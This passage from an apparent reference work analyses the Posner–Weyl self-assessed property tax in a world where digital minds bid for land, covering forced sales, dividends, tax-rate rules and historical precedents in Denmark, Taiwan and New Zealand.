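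In his review for the Cato Institute, Henderson calculates that a 7% tax on his house, worth about $900,000, would cost him $63,000 a year. He has lived there for 32 years and raised his children there, so to be safe he would probably declare $1 million and pay $70,000. He objects both to the bill and to having to put a price on those years.

His estimate of the bill is too high, because the tax would lower house prices. With a 5% return on other investments, a $900,000 house would sell for $375,000 under a 7% tax. If he still added $100,000 to that price for his attachment to the house, he would owe $33,250 a year, about half of his estimate but still a lot for many retired people. A forced sale would bring him $475,000. Posner and Weyl point out that a seller saves when she buys her next home, and he could buy a similar house and keep $100,000. He would be much worse off if he needed the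 money for something whose price had not fallen, such as nursing care.

Some objections of this kind are really objections to buying and selling homes at all. Sankaran (2025), in *Cash rules everything around me*, argues that complaints about alienation in housing markets rest on doubtful evidence if they are meant to explain unjust distribution, and condemn far too much if they are meant to condemn markets as such. Neither problem applies to the complaint about the $200,000 sale, because it concerns an owner who must sell for half of what she would accept.

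### A street where the neighbours sell one by one

A home's value to its owner also depends on what surrounds it. Fennell imagines five friends, A to E, who live on the same street and often meet to play Scrabble. B might value his home at $400,000 while his friends are there, but at only $100,000 if it were the last one left on the block. If a developer buys the other four homes, B's home becomes worth $300,000 less to him, and the developer doesn't compensate him.

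The loss can also build up gradually. Suppose each of the five homes is worth $100,000 to its owner, plus $75,000 for every friend who still lives on the same street. After each sale, the remaining owners lower their declared prices to avoid paying tax on value they have lost.

| Sale | Price paid | Value of each remaining home afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | $400,000 | $325,000 |
| Second | $325,000 | $250,000 |
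| Third | $250,000 | $175,000 |
| Fourth | $175,000 | $100,000 |
| Fifth | $100,000 | none left |

The buyer pays $1.25 million for homes that were worth $2 million to the people living in them. If the cleared block is worth $1.5 million to him, he gains $250,000 and the households lose $750,000 in total. He would not have bought all five homes at once for $2 million. The fifth household is $300,000 worse off than before the first friend left, even though its sale looks fair because it received its full acceptance price.

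This works only if the owners don't realise that someone wants the whole block, because otherwise they would keep their prices up. But if many separate buyers each took one plot, there would be no plan to discover. Very high bids would reduce the harm, because a household could sell early for more than $400,000, provided it could afford to declare that much.

Developers already buy out some neighbours first to make a street less attractive to the rest. Fennell thinks the tax would make this harder to resist, because no neighbour could refuse to sell. An owner would also struggle to allow for this tactic in her price. For example, someone with a good view of the Empire State Building can't know whether the person buying her home also plans to buy the building and knock it down.

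Fennell suggests letting an owner like B force the developer to buy his home along with the others, or allowing purchases only in fixed blocks. If B had this right, the developer in the table would have to pay up to $2 million and would probably go elsewhere. But someone would have to decide which homes belonged together, and it is unclear who should have to buy the last house if four unrelated digital minds had bought the others. Fennell also mentions land readjustment, used in several countries, which gives residents a share of the redeveloped land worth at least as much as what they gave up. They can stay in the same community, which a cash payment does not guarantee.

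Weyl has since written a good deal about community, including *A Crossroads, Not an Island* (Hitzig and Weyl 2019), which argues that people get their individuality from the communities they belong to, and that economic institutions should help new communities form and let older ones decay if they no longer serve their members. The Scrabble players' community still served its members when the buyer arrived, but their declared prices could not protect it because each price covered only one house.

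### What the seller can do with the money

In the earlier district, a plot is worth $60,000 a year to buyers and sells for $800,000 under a 2.5% tax. A household there that can spend $15,000 a year on the tax declares $600,000, and a digital mind buys the plot at that price. At a 5% return, the $600,000 brings in $30,000 a year. With the $15,000 it no longer pays in tax, the household has $45,000 a year for housing.

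The household's old plot would cost it $60,000 a year, either in rent or in lost interest if it bought the plot back at the market price. It can therefore afford to rent or buy a place about three quarters as valuable. Even if the buyer had paid the full $800,000, the household would have had $55,000 a year, which is not enough to stay.

Buying another home under the same tax has a further drawback. The household can never declare more than $600,000 on a budget of $15,000, so however much land prices rise, it will never sell for more than that. If prices double, the next forced sale will bring the same $600,000, which will buy half as much land as before. (Land that it rents out doesn't have this problem, because the rent rises too and helps to pay the tax.)

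The alternative is to rent and invest the money in whatever made the buyers rich. Suppose the household rents a smaller place for $30,000 in the first year and pays the rent entirely from its $600,000. The table shows how long the money lasts if the household pays at the end of each year.

| Yearly return on the savings | Yearly growth of rents | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | indefinitely |
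| 5% | 5% | 21 years |
| 5% | 20% | 10 years |
| 20% | 20% | 24 years |
| 25% | 20% | indefinitely |

The savings keep pace with rents if their return exceeds rent growth by at least the share of the savings spent on the first year's rent, which is 5% here. As before, if rents rise as fast as the buyers' wealth, a household that earns the same return as the buyers but spends a larger share of its wealth will fall behind. The last row matches the earlier illustration of Korinek and Lockwood's AI entity.

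Poorer sellers would fall behind. A household that received only $200,000 and paid the same rent would spend 15% of its savings in the first year. To keep up, it would need a return that exceeded rent growth by 15 percentage points.

The return must also be counted after tax, because Posner and Weyl would apply the tax to company shares as well. The seller also has to be able to buy the right assets. If human shareholders own the companies that are bidding for land, she can buy shares too. If digital minds own their capital directly, they may not offer any shares. A tax on all property would help her, since their computers would be registered at declared prices and she could force a sale just as they did. But she might have trouble earning as much from the machines as the digital minds had.

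The seller is also paid only after the assets that made the buyer rich have risen in value, and the cap on her declared price has kept her from sharing fully in the rise in land values.

### Needs that a bid does not measure

A person needs about 2,500 kilocalories of food a day, or roughly 1,060 kilowatt-hours a year. Suppose that growing this food takes half an acre. Based on the earlier figure for solar panels, covering the same land with them would produce about 158,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, about 150 times as much energy. A buyer who made a profit of one cent per kilowatt-hour would earn nearly $1,600 a year. Someone with an income of $1,200 cannot match that, even if she needs the half acre to survive.

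Her income limits what she can bid for the field, but not the lowest price she would accept for it. As long as shops sell food she can afford, she might accept a modest sum. If digital minds were buying most of the fields, she might not sell the last one at any price, but the price she could afford to declare would be no higher than before. The same is true of a place to sleep and of fuel in winter.

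The sale price is enough for a forced seller only while it can still buy elsewhere what her land provided. Better technology might help by growing more food on less land. Rising demand for fields would reduce what her money could buy, and would raise food prices for people who never owned a field and so received no payment.

Digital minds also have needs. Many of Hanson's ems earn little more than the cost of their hardware and electricity, so a hall full of them might be bidding for the land in order to survive. If those minds count morally, need alone does not settle who should have the land. But an operator can store an em and run it again years later, while a person who goes without food for two or three months dies.

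### Compared with eminent domain

Under eminent domain, American governments can already take private property for public use if they pay compensation, which courts usually set at market value. Posner and Weyl consider this worse for owners than the tax. Appraisals are notoriously unreliable, and owners usually receive too little. Market value also ignores an owner's attachment to her home, which the price she declares under the tax would include.

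That is true only of owners who can afford to declare it. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 to its owner and $300,000 to other buyers. Ignoring the tax's effect on prices, her loss at a 2.5% rate depends on her budget as follows.

| Yearly budget for the tax | Declared price | Loss in a forced sale | Loss under eminent domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $7,500 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
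| $10,000 | $400,000 | none | $100,000 |

An owner who can declare more than the market value does better under the tax than with a court award, and one who cannot declare even the market value does worse. As digital minds pushed market values up, more and more households would be unable to declare the market value, and court awards would rise while those households' declared prices stayed the same.

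Owners already face a very small risk of a forced sale at market value through condemnation, the legal term for a government taking, as one commenter under Henderson's Econlib post points out to people alarmed by the tax. Posner and Weyl say that where forced sales are extremely rare, people do not take the possibility seriously. Under the tax, anyone could buy at any time, without having to show a public purpose.

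They also argue that an owner should not care whether the government or a private person takes her property, because her loss is the same if the payment is the same. But if the government takes it to build a road, she may at least drive on the road, and she can vote against the officials who planned it.

### Whether such sales are expropriation

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Posner and Weyl see no constitutional problem if the government applies the tax to land it already owns, because a landlord is largely free to set the terms of a lease. For privately owned land, they admit that the tax removes a valuable part of ownership, the right to exclude. They still think it is constitutional, because American law has often redefined property without compensating those who lost by it. Early on, many states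 abolished the fee tail, which guaranteed that land would pass to the original owner's direct descendants, and the descendants lost their right to inherit without compensation. Later, legislatures ended husbands' rights to their wives' wages and property income, and Posner and Weyl could find no record of a debate about compensation. On this view, the clause protects people whom the government singles out but does not block general reforms.

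They are less sure about modern case law. They know of no case about anything similar, and a court might hold that the tax is a regulatory taking, meaning a rule that restricts property so much that the government must compensate the owner.

Hanson also thinks the tax differs less from existing law than its critics suppose. Lawyers distinguish a property rule, under which an owner may refuse any offer, from a liability rule, under which someone may take a thing and pay for it. In *Between Property and Liability* (Overcoming Bias), he grants that the tax can weaken a simple, absolute property right, but describes property and liability as two extreme solutions that have long coexisted.

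Henderson objects to the tax precisely because it makes property rights conditional, and he also calls it coercive. The book *Radical Markets* replies to such charges that the present system is coercive too, because people with few skills must accept harsh work, starve or submit to the indignities of welfare. Henderson answers that a newly freed slave in 1865 would have understood the difference between poverty and coercion. A household that cannot afford the tax is coerced under both definitions, the book's because it must sell for lack of money and Henderson's because the law compels the sale.

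The precedents are also less helpful when the buyers are very rich. The Supreme Court approved a Hawaii law that forced sales of housing to break up an oligarchy's hold on land, and Posner and Weyl cite the case in support. That law moved land from a few owners to many residents, but sales to digital minds could easily concentrate ownership.

A similar problem affects the argument from freedom. Hitzig and Weyl report that Dagan (2019), in *Why Markets?*, objected that applying the tax to people's main homes would limit their choice and autonomy. They reply that the owner loses only a little freedom, since she can still pay a premium for complete security, while everyone else gains income and the freedom to buy her home. In a feudal society, they note, the tax would let landless serfs buy parts of their lords' estates. They accept that the calculation is subtler for homes today, and that the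 tax should not be applied to homes first. The feudal example works because the owners are rich and the buyers are poor. If the owner is a pensioner and the buyers are the richest minds on Earth, she may not be able to pay the premium, and her equally poor neighbours gain no useful freedom from a price that only a digital mind can pay.

Forcing a sale also needs a good public reason, and for land the reason is supposed to be owners' monopoly power. Wyman (2019), in *Property in Radical Markets*, questions whether private land ownership creates a monopoly problem that policymakers need to worry about now.

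If the tax is a taking, the taking probably happens when the law takes effect, because that is when owners lose the right to refuse a sale. Later sales only apply that law, and people who buy land afterwards never had that right. Posner and Weyl suggest that if a court required compensation, the government could phase the tax in slowly or borrow to pay owners.

Suppose landowners received full compensation for the fall in value. A 2.5% tax would lower the price of a plot worth $30,000 a year to buyers from $600,000 to $400,000, so its owner would receive $200,000. At 5% interest, that would earn $10,000 a year, enough to pay the tax on $400,000, and she could stay without spending any other money. If the plot's value to buyers later rose to $120,000 a year, the tax would be $40,000 a year, and the interest would cover a quarter of it. To remain protected, she would have had to invest the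 compensation in something that rose in value as fast as the land.

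## Who receives the tax revenue and who sets the rate

Whether a household can keep up with rising bids depends partly on where its tax money goes. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments, a household with an ordinary home may get back as much as it pays. (The calculations below are this reference's own, with invented figures, unless the text names a source.)

### How much money there would be

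Posner and Weyl expect the tax to raise 10 to 20% of national income in most developed countries if it covers nearly all property. That is between a third and two thirds of capital income, which they define as all income except pay for work. The government could use the money to cut other taxes, pay for public goods, compensate owners whose property lost value, or reduce inequality.

They also consider paying everyone a universal basic income from the revenue, and defend this partly on grounds of efficiency. Neighbours, workers and voters all affect what a property is worth, so a share of the revenue gives them a reason to protect its value. They cite the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams, which implies that the money should go to people in proportion to how much their efforts can raise the value of capital.

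That argument would weaken as digital minds took over the work. A digital mind that runs a power station adds more to the land's value than a pensioner in the next town does, so by this standard it has a better claim to the revenue. The pensioner's claim would have to rest on something else, such as need or equal citizenship.

The government might also need the money for other spending. Korinek and Lockwood put American taxes at about 25% of GDP, and show that as labour's share of income falls towards zero, so does the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of output. If wages collapsed, revenue of 10 to 20% of national income would not replace the taxes Americans pay now.

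However, the revenue would grow if capital earned a larger share of national income. A tax that takes a third of capital's earnings raises 10% of national income when capital earns 30% of it, and 30% when capital earns 90%. Posner and Weyl count this as a lasting benefit, since the public would keep its share of capital's earnings however much of national income went to capital.

### What an equal dividend does for a household

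Let A be the total declared value of all taxed property and N the number of people who receive the dividend. The government collects τA a year and pays each recipient τA/N. A household with one recipient that can spend y a year from its own money now has y + τA/N for the tax, so its highest affordable price is

(y + τA/N)/τ = y/τ + A/N.

If all the tax revenue is paid out in equal dividends, the highest price a household can afford to declare rises by the average taxed value per recipient, whatever the tax rate. For example, suppose the rate is 2.5% and the average taxed value per recipient is $500,000. A household with $10,000 of its own money to spend on the tax can then declare up to $900,000, compared with $400,000 without the dividend. A household with no money of its own to spend on the tax could still declare $500,000.

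Paying the revenue out as a dividend would let many people stay in the district described earlier. When a plot there sells for $800,000 under a 2.5% tax, half the households cannot pay the $20,000 bill. A dividend of $12,500 cuts the net bill to $7,500, so about 19% have to leave. If bids and A/N both double, 38% have to leave with the dividend, and everyone has to leave without it.

The dividend only delays the departure of households whose homes are worth more than A/N, because the gap between the tax and the dividend keeps growing. If bids outgrow household budgets by 20% a year, the last household leaves after about fifteen years instead of ten. If A/N is at least as high as the price of a plot and keeps pace with it, nobody has to leave.

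All of this assumes that people can spend the dividend on the tax. Someone who has lost her job and needs $20,000 a year for food and other necessities has a y of minus $20,000. At a 2.5% rate, that lowers the price she can declare by $800,000, which is more than the dividend adds. She would spend the whole $12,500 on living costs and still be short. People can also declare less if the government spends some of the revenue on other things, because the dividend is smaller. If it pays out only half of the revenue, the household that could declare $900,000 can declare only $650,000.

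### What copying does to the dividend

Suppose digital minds are also eligible, and copying multiplies the number of recipients by ten. The table shows the highest price that the household with $10,000 a year to spare could afford, still at a 2.5% rate.

| Who receives the dividend | What the copies own | A/N | Highest affordable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before any copying | (no copies) | $500,000 | $900,000 |
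| Everyone | Nothing | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Everyone | $500,000 each | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Biological humans only | Nothing | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Biological humans only | $500,000 each | $5 million | $5.4 million |

Copies that each bring average assets don't reduce the dividend, because they add as much to the revenue as they take out, though they may still bid more for the household's land. The dividend falls when copies own little. For example, a rich mind that splits its wealth among ten thousand copies adds nothing to total assets (A) but adds nearly ten thousand to the number of recipients (N).

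The dividend would also encourage such copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that the energy one person needs could sustain 120 digital minds. If the same ratio applied to all living costs, and a person needed $12,000 a year, a digital mind would need $100. A copy that collected $12,500 a year and cost $100 to run would be very profitable for whoever made it. Copying would continue until the dividend had fallen to about $100, when there would be 125 times as many recipients. The dividend would then add only $4,000 to the price a household could declare.

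Shulman and Bostrom conclude that any equal basic income would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards what a digital mind needs. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most would be no better for humans, since a payment that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

They point out that if humans could make a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict reproduction too. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. But a bond that covered only a digital mind's needs would not keep the dividend from shrinking. At 5% interest, a $2,000 bond pays $100 a year forever, but a copy has to bring $500,000 to leave A/N unchanged. Alternatively, a mind and all its copies could share one dividend.

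Paying the revenue only to biological humans would be simpler, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also see possible defences, since states already give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and many people accept protecting minorities who are expensive to support. They think preserving some human privileges could be defensible as a practical compromise.

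Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, very tentatively suggest minimum shares for humans. They think there is a strong case that everybody should get at least a fantastically good life, and a weaker one that the humans alive at the transition should control perhaps 10% of all accessible resources. For comparison, a 2.5% tax with a dividend paid only to humans would give them about a third of what all taxed property yields each year, but no control of the property.

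### A tax rate that follows turnover

Posner and Weyl want to leave officials little discretion over the rate. They would sort property into a few broad categories, such as real estate, equipment and heirlooms, and set the rate for each by a rule that is easy to audit, for example the observed turnover rate or some proportion of it. This makes sense when turnover is stable for each kind of property, but turnover depends on who the buyers are and on the tax itself.

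The model in "How an owner chooses the declared price" shows how. If a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything up to B, and the owner's acceptance price is γ, the chance of sale is

q = (1 + τ − γ/B)/2.

If the rule sets τ at half of q, the rate and the turnover settle where

τ = (1 − γ/B)/3.

The table uses an acceptance price of $800,000 (γ = 0.8 if B is in millions). It also shows a rule that sets the tax rate equal to turnover.

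| Rule | Most a buyer might pay | Rate settles at | Chance of sale | Declared price | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of turnover | $1 million | 6.7% | 13% | $867,000 | $58,000 |
| Half of turnover | $10 million | 31% | 61% | $3.9 million | $1.2 million |
| Equal to turnover | $1 million | 20% | 20% | $800,000 | $160,000 |
| Equal to turnover | $10 million | 92% | 92% | $800,000 | $736,000 |

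Richer buyers raise turnover, and the rule then raises the tax. The higher tax makes owners declare lower values, which raises turnover again. Most of the increase would come at the first revision. If the rate is 6.7% when the richer buyers arrive, it rises to 25% at the first revision, 29% at the second and 30% at the third.

The rule allocates the house efficiently, because most of the new buyers would pay more for it than its owner would accept. But when the tax rate is set equal to the turnover rate, she receives only the lowest price she would accept and none of the gain from the sale, however rich the buyer is.

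Owners who are short of cash do far worse. Suppose every household in a category can spend $20,000 a year on the tax, and each home attracts one ordinary human buyer a year, whose maximum price is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. At a 2.5% rate, the households declare $800,000 and a fifth of the homes sell. Under the half-of-turnover rule, the next rate is 10%, so the households can declare only $200,000 and four fifths of the homes sell. The rate then jumps to 40% and settles near 48%, with homes declared at about $42,000.

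The model is exaggerated, because a higher tax would also lower bids, and few homes attract a serious buyer every year. The new owners would probably be able to declare higher prices, too, so turnover and the rate would eventually come down, but only after the original households had left.

Posner and Weyl also use the stability of the rate to answer the worry that a new tax will lead people to expect further increases. They say that a tax with a clear efficiency purpose is less likely to keep rising, because its best rate has no reason to rise over time, except as governments get better at crediting owners for their investments. The best rate would also rise if differences in wealth between buyers and owners grew, and the turnover rule would then raise the tax rate without a vote.

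They worry about manipulation. If the categories were too narrow, owners might declare higher prices to reduce turnover and so lower their tax rate. Rich buyers could instead increase turnover to raise the rate. In a category of 10,000 homes, a group of companies that sold 1,000 homes to each other every year would add ten percentage points to turnover and, under the half-of-turnover rule, five to the tax rate. Officials would have to exclude such sales, which is difficult if the register hides the buyers' identities.

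A high rate also makes households more dependent on the dividend. At 31%, $10,000 a year of an owner's own money covers the tax on a declared price of only about $32,000, compared with $400,000 at 2.5%. The rest of her protection against a forced sale would have to come from A/N, so it would depend on whoever decides who is eligible for the dividend.

### Taxing digital capital as a harvest

Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all the capital and ask what tax rate would best support humans. They compare the entity's capital to a growing tree. If the government harvests too much, the tree grows slowly and later generations get less, but if it harvests too little, earlier generations go without for the sake of a distant and much richer future.

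If the entity starts the year with $100 of capital and has $120 after its own spending, a 4% tax gives humans $4.80 and leaves $115.20 as next year's capital.

In the simplest version, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on next year's consumption relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. The rate does not depend on how productive the capital is or on the AI entity's preferences. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, which favours a lower tax, but it also makes people richer later, which favours taking more now. In this version the two effects cancel exactly.

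If people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later, the second effect is stronger. With a common estimate of that willingness and capital that grows by 20% a year before tax, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11%. The table shows what humans would receive at these two rates, and at the 31% from the turnover rule, for each $100 of capital that the AI entity owns at the start.

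| Tax rate | First payment | Change in later payments | Payment 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.80 | up 15% a year | $81 |
| 11% | $13.20 | up 7% a year | $49 |
| 31% | $37.20 | down 17% a year | $0.85 |

The 4% tax starts to pay more than the 11% tax after about 14 years. A rate of 31% might follow from how often houses are sold, but a 31% tax on machines would use up the capital that humans were living on. The rate that moves property to the highest bidder is calculated differently from the rate that best supports humans, and the two would match only by luck.

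If humans received a constant share of the AI entity's capital each year, their payments would grow as fast as that capital. A household living off these payments would not fall behind, as one living off its own investments could. The dividend would keep pace with digital wealth if land bids rose at the same rate and the number of recipients stayed the same. The government could also collect this tax without forcing anyone to sell a home.

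Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments should also tax economic rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to get someone to supply something. The rent from unimproved land is the classic example, since taxing it does not reduce the amount of land. They add that radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits could become more important sources of rent. Land that humans live on would be a natural target for such a tax, so it matters whether the revenue is returned to the people living there.

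The model assumes that the AI entity cannot resist the tax or move its capital abroad. Posner and Weyl would charge people who take property out of the country roughly the tax they would have owed on it over the rest of its useful life. But a digital mind could avoid that charge by building its next machines in another country.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. They would collect it where people use the models, which would make it harder to avoid by moving the computers. But because they would tax only final consumption, the tax would miss whatever AI systems did for their own purposes, which Korinek and Lockwood's harvest is meant to cover.

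### Who votes on the rate and on eligibility

Korinek and Lockwood assume that the planner values only human welfare and that the AI entity has no vote. Without these assumptions, the tax revenue could go to anyone.

Posner and Weyl hope that software could eventually run the register, collect the tax and distribute the money by fixed rules, perhaps on a blockchain, with very little human oversight. This would make it harder for officials to abuse the system, but somebody would still have to write the rules and decide who gets the money.

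If copies of digital minds can vote, someone could gain control of the tax rate and revenue by paying to run enough copies. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and a national income of $10 trillion, so that the tax raises $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year. If each digital mind costs $100 a year to run, 101 million of them could outvote the humans for about $10 billion a year, which is about 1% or less of the revenue they would then control. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies of herself might have to share her vote with them.

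Digital minds would want different tax policies. Copies who owned nothing would gain from a high rate and an equal dividend, as would many poor humans. Rich digital minds would lose from a high rate on their computers, but they might welcome one on land because it would make land cheaper to buy and harder for poor owners to keep.

Separate categories would make that combination possible. Suppose the $500,000 of taxed value per recipient consists of $100,000 in land and $400,000 in computers. At 2.5% on both, the household with $10,000 a year to spare can declare $900,000, counting its share of the revenue. If voters exempt computers, it can declare $500,000. If they also raise the rate on land to 7%, it can declare about $243,000, ignoring the fall in land prices. Voters could make these changes without passing any explicit rule about who may own a home.

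The government's own finances could push in the same direction. In the earlier example of a site worth $4 million to a digital mind, the household pays $20,000 a year in tax. If the digital mind buys the site and declares $4 million, it pays $100,000. Each such forced sale brings the treasury another $80,000 a year and slightly raises everyone else's dividend.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), as summarised by Irwin and colleagues, that governments respond to citizens largely because they need them as workers and taxpayers. They expect that if AI replaces humans as the main source of growth, governments will need people's support much less and will have less reason to serve them. Irwin and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and say that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty.

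That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have long spent oil money on public services and jobs for their citizens. The comparison still supports the weaker claim that people in such states depend on what their rulers choose to share. Even if a dividend from digital wealth were generous for decades, a government that no longer needed the people receiving it could cut it.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Korinek and Lockwood suggest giving the public shares in AI companies early, through a national investment fund or by spreading ownership among citizens, which would rely less on future votes on taxes. If the self-assessed tax covered company shares, however, these holdings would also need declared prices, and a richer buyer could force their sale, just as with a citizen's house.

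A constitution could fix the rate and the list of recipients. Bostrom and Shulman think AI could make such commitments very stable, because people could build AI systems that permanently enforce a treaty or protect a minority's rights. They warn that the same technology could preserve a tyranny, and they advise against making too many permanent choices early. Humans and digital minds would also both need to trust the enforcer. If humans designed it together with far more capable minds, they might not notice a hidden flaw. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable side could design it and let the other side inspect it, but this works only if humans can build a good enough enforcer.

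## What happened where declared prices have been used

Several governments have taxed people on values they named themselves and reserved a right to buy at those values. In each case only the state could buy, so none of them is a full test of a tax that lets anyone buy. They do show what people declare when they think a purchase is unlikely, and what an owner can lose when one comes anyway. (The worked examples are again this reference's own.)

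### The Danish Sound Dues

From 1429 to 1857 the Danish crown charged a toll on foreign ships that passed through the Sound, the narrow strait between Denmark and Sweden. At first each ship paid a fixed amount. In 1567 King Frederik II added a charge of 1 to 2% of the cargo's value. According to *De speltheorie van de Sonttol* (Haan, Heijnen and colleagues, 2008), his officers asked each skipper what the cargo was worth and taxed him on the answer, but the king could buy the whole cargo at that figure instead.

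According to Hvidegaard, the king's toll income rose from 45,000 rixdollars in 1566 to 132,500 in 1567, of which 92,000 came from the new charge. Denmark dropped the charge in 1568 under pressure from Spain, then restored it in 1571, when Spain's position in the Netherlands was weak.

It is much less clear how often a king bought anything. Haan and colleagues give no count of purchases, and History Today's *Elsinore and the Danish Sound Dues* attributes the right to buy to "at least one Danish monarch."

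The crown's toll registers record about 1.8 million passages. Few ships could slip past the castle and the guard ship, so skippers cheated by misdeclaring their cargo, according to Veluwenkamp, Scheltjens and van der Woude in *Sound Toll Registers Online*. For bulky goods such as grain, flax and hemp, fraud ran at perhaps 25 to 50% between 1580 and 1618, when officers seem to have hardly checked the declarations. It fell after 1618, when they began to check more systematically.

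If the king still held his right to buy in those decades, it did little to keep skippers honest, and inspections did more. But a right to buy at the declared value works badly against a skipper who leaves goods off his declaration. To address this, Posner and Weyl would let anyone who finds unlisted property take it. Land would be easier to police than cargo because owners can't hide it.

Haan and colleagues' model suggests that fully honest declarations were never likely. The skipper knows that his cargo is worth v and declares m. The king can collect the tax tm, where t is the tax rate, or buy the cargo and gain v − m. The two are worth the same to him when

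tm = v − m, so m = v/(1 + t).

Suppose a skipper declares a value of m for a cargo worth v, and the king either buys it at m, with probability p, or taxes the declared value at rate t. The skipper loses p(v − m) + (1 − p)tm on average. When p = t/(1 + t), this loss does not depend on m, so the skipper has no reason to change his declaration. When m = v/(1 + t), the king gains as much from buying as from taxing, so he has no reason to change how often he buys. At a 2% rate, the skipper declares about 98% of the true value and the king buys one cargo in 51, picked at random.

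The model has many other solutions, but all of them give the king the same average revenue. To collect 2% of the true value, he only has to set the rate at about 2.04%. The published version, *Sound taxation?* (Haan, Heijnen and colleagues, 2012), also concludes that the rule does not produce truthful declarations but does let the authorities collect the tax they intended.

The same strategy would be alarming if applied to homes. Under a 2.5% yearly tax, the government would buy one home in 41 each year at random, for about 98% of its value, and after 28 years it would have bought out about half of the original households. Haan and colleagues acknowledge the moral objection that the state would be taking homes from people who had done nothing unusual. A skipper's goods were generally for sale anyway, so a royal purchase mostly changed who bought them, but a family that wants to stay in its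 home doesn't want to sell at all.

Danish ships and goods were exempt throughout, and Swedish ones were exempt from 1650 to 1710. The toll therefore fell mostly on foreigners, who had no say in Danish law.

### Sun Yat-sen's proposal and Taiwan

Sun Yat-sen proposed a land tax on the same principle in 1905. Each owner would declare the value of his land, and the state would tax him on that value and could buy the land at that price at any time. Sun expected the fear of a cheap purchase to stop owners from declaring too little, and the yearly tax to stop them from declaring too much. He wanted the public to receive the rise in land values as cities grew. *The Land Reform Movement in China* (Taiwan Review, 1955) quotes the article on declared values and government purchase from his 1924 national programme. Niou and Tan's *An analysis of Dr. Sun Yat-sen's self-assessment scheme for land taxation*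 (1994) analyses the idea formally.

In 1954, Sun's followers, who had moved their government to Taiwan, passed a statute based on his proposal. *Policies and Mechanisms on Land Value Capture* (Lam and Tsui 1998) lists its four principles: fair assessment, taxation of the declared value, a government option to buy at that value, and public benefit from later increases in value. Officials began to apply the statute in 1956, on 19,200 hectares in 60 areas.

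Officials in Taiwan did not use their right to buy. Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964) attributes this to unspecified "technical difficulties". An amendment of February 1964 extended the statute to 80,000 hectares and restated the threat of purchase. Officials would first publish their own assessment of each plot. If an owner declared less than 80% of that assessment, the government could either buy the land at the declared value or tax it at the assessed one.

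Owners had a month to respond, and the owners of 97% of the urban land did so.

| Declared value | Share of declarations |
|---|---|
| Above the official assessment | 0.87% |
| Equal to the assessment | 34.55% |
| 80% of the assessment | 64.44% |
| Below 80% of the assessment | 0.14% |

Almost no owners seem to have set their own price. About two thirds declared the lowest value that carried no penalty, and most of the rest copied the official value. In practice, Taiwan had an assessed tax with a 20% discount for anyone who asked for it. The declarations therefore reflect what officials thought the land was worth, and very little of what owners thought.

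Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, studied the Taiwanese records for 1954 to 1977 to test whether owners' valuations would give fair compensation when the state takes land. He found that most owners declared less than market value, mainly because the chance that the state would take their land was much lower than the tax rate.

Weyl and Zhang's theorem about the chance of sale would predict this. Suppose the tax rate is 1% and the state takes one plot in a thousand each year. Adding $10,000 to the declared price costs the owner $100 a year in tax and raises her expected compensation by only $10 a year. Declaring as little as the rules allow is therefore a sensible bet, though it went wrong for the few owners who lost their land. In a later post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, Chang summed up his studies of Taiwan as showing "systematic under-compensation."

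Taiwan's system included the land under homes. Owner-occupiers paid a lower rate of 1% on plots of up to 300 square metres, while owners of other urban land paid 1.5% to 7%, depending on how much they held. Small householders thus had little reason to fear a forced purchase.

Land values also rose so fast that an old declaration could have been dangerous for the owner. By 1964 average values were three to six times those of 1956. If an owner declared 80% of the assessment in 1956, land values then rose fivefold, and nobody updated the figure, a buyer in 1964 could have bought her plot for 16% of its value.

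House prices in Taipei later rose faster than household budgets, a smaller version of what human households could face in an economy of digital minds. From 1985 to 1990, by Lam and Tsui's figures, house prices rose almost fivefold while income per person rose two and a half times. Prices outgrew incomes by about 14% a year, between the middle and fast cases in "How long a household can afford to keep its land". By 1993 prices had slipped a little, incomes had risen by another third, and most of the gap had closed. Under a self-assessed tax open to private buyers, many families might have lost their homes at the peak, only a few years before they could have afforded them again.

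### Two governments that did buy

New Zealand used a similar rule in the 1890s, when its Liberal government wanted to break up large estates and settle small farmers on them. Official valuers put the Cheviot estate, 85,603 acres in the South Island, at £303,183. The estate's trustees said it was worth £260,220. In September 1892 they wrote to the Commissioner of Taxes and called on him either to lower the assessment to their figure or to buy the land. The New Zealand House of Representatives' *Cheviot Estate* reproduces the letter.

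The New Zealand government could have lowered its valuation of the Cheviot Estate, but it bought the estate instead. The official order in the New Zealand Gazette's *Government Orders and Schedules* sets the price at £260,220, "being the value of such lands as specified in the return." That was 14% less than the state's own valuers thought the estate was worth. NZHistory's *State buys Cheviot Estate* dates the takeover to April 1893 and calls it the first purchase under the policy.

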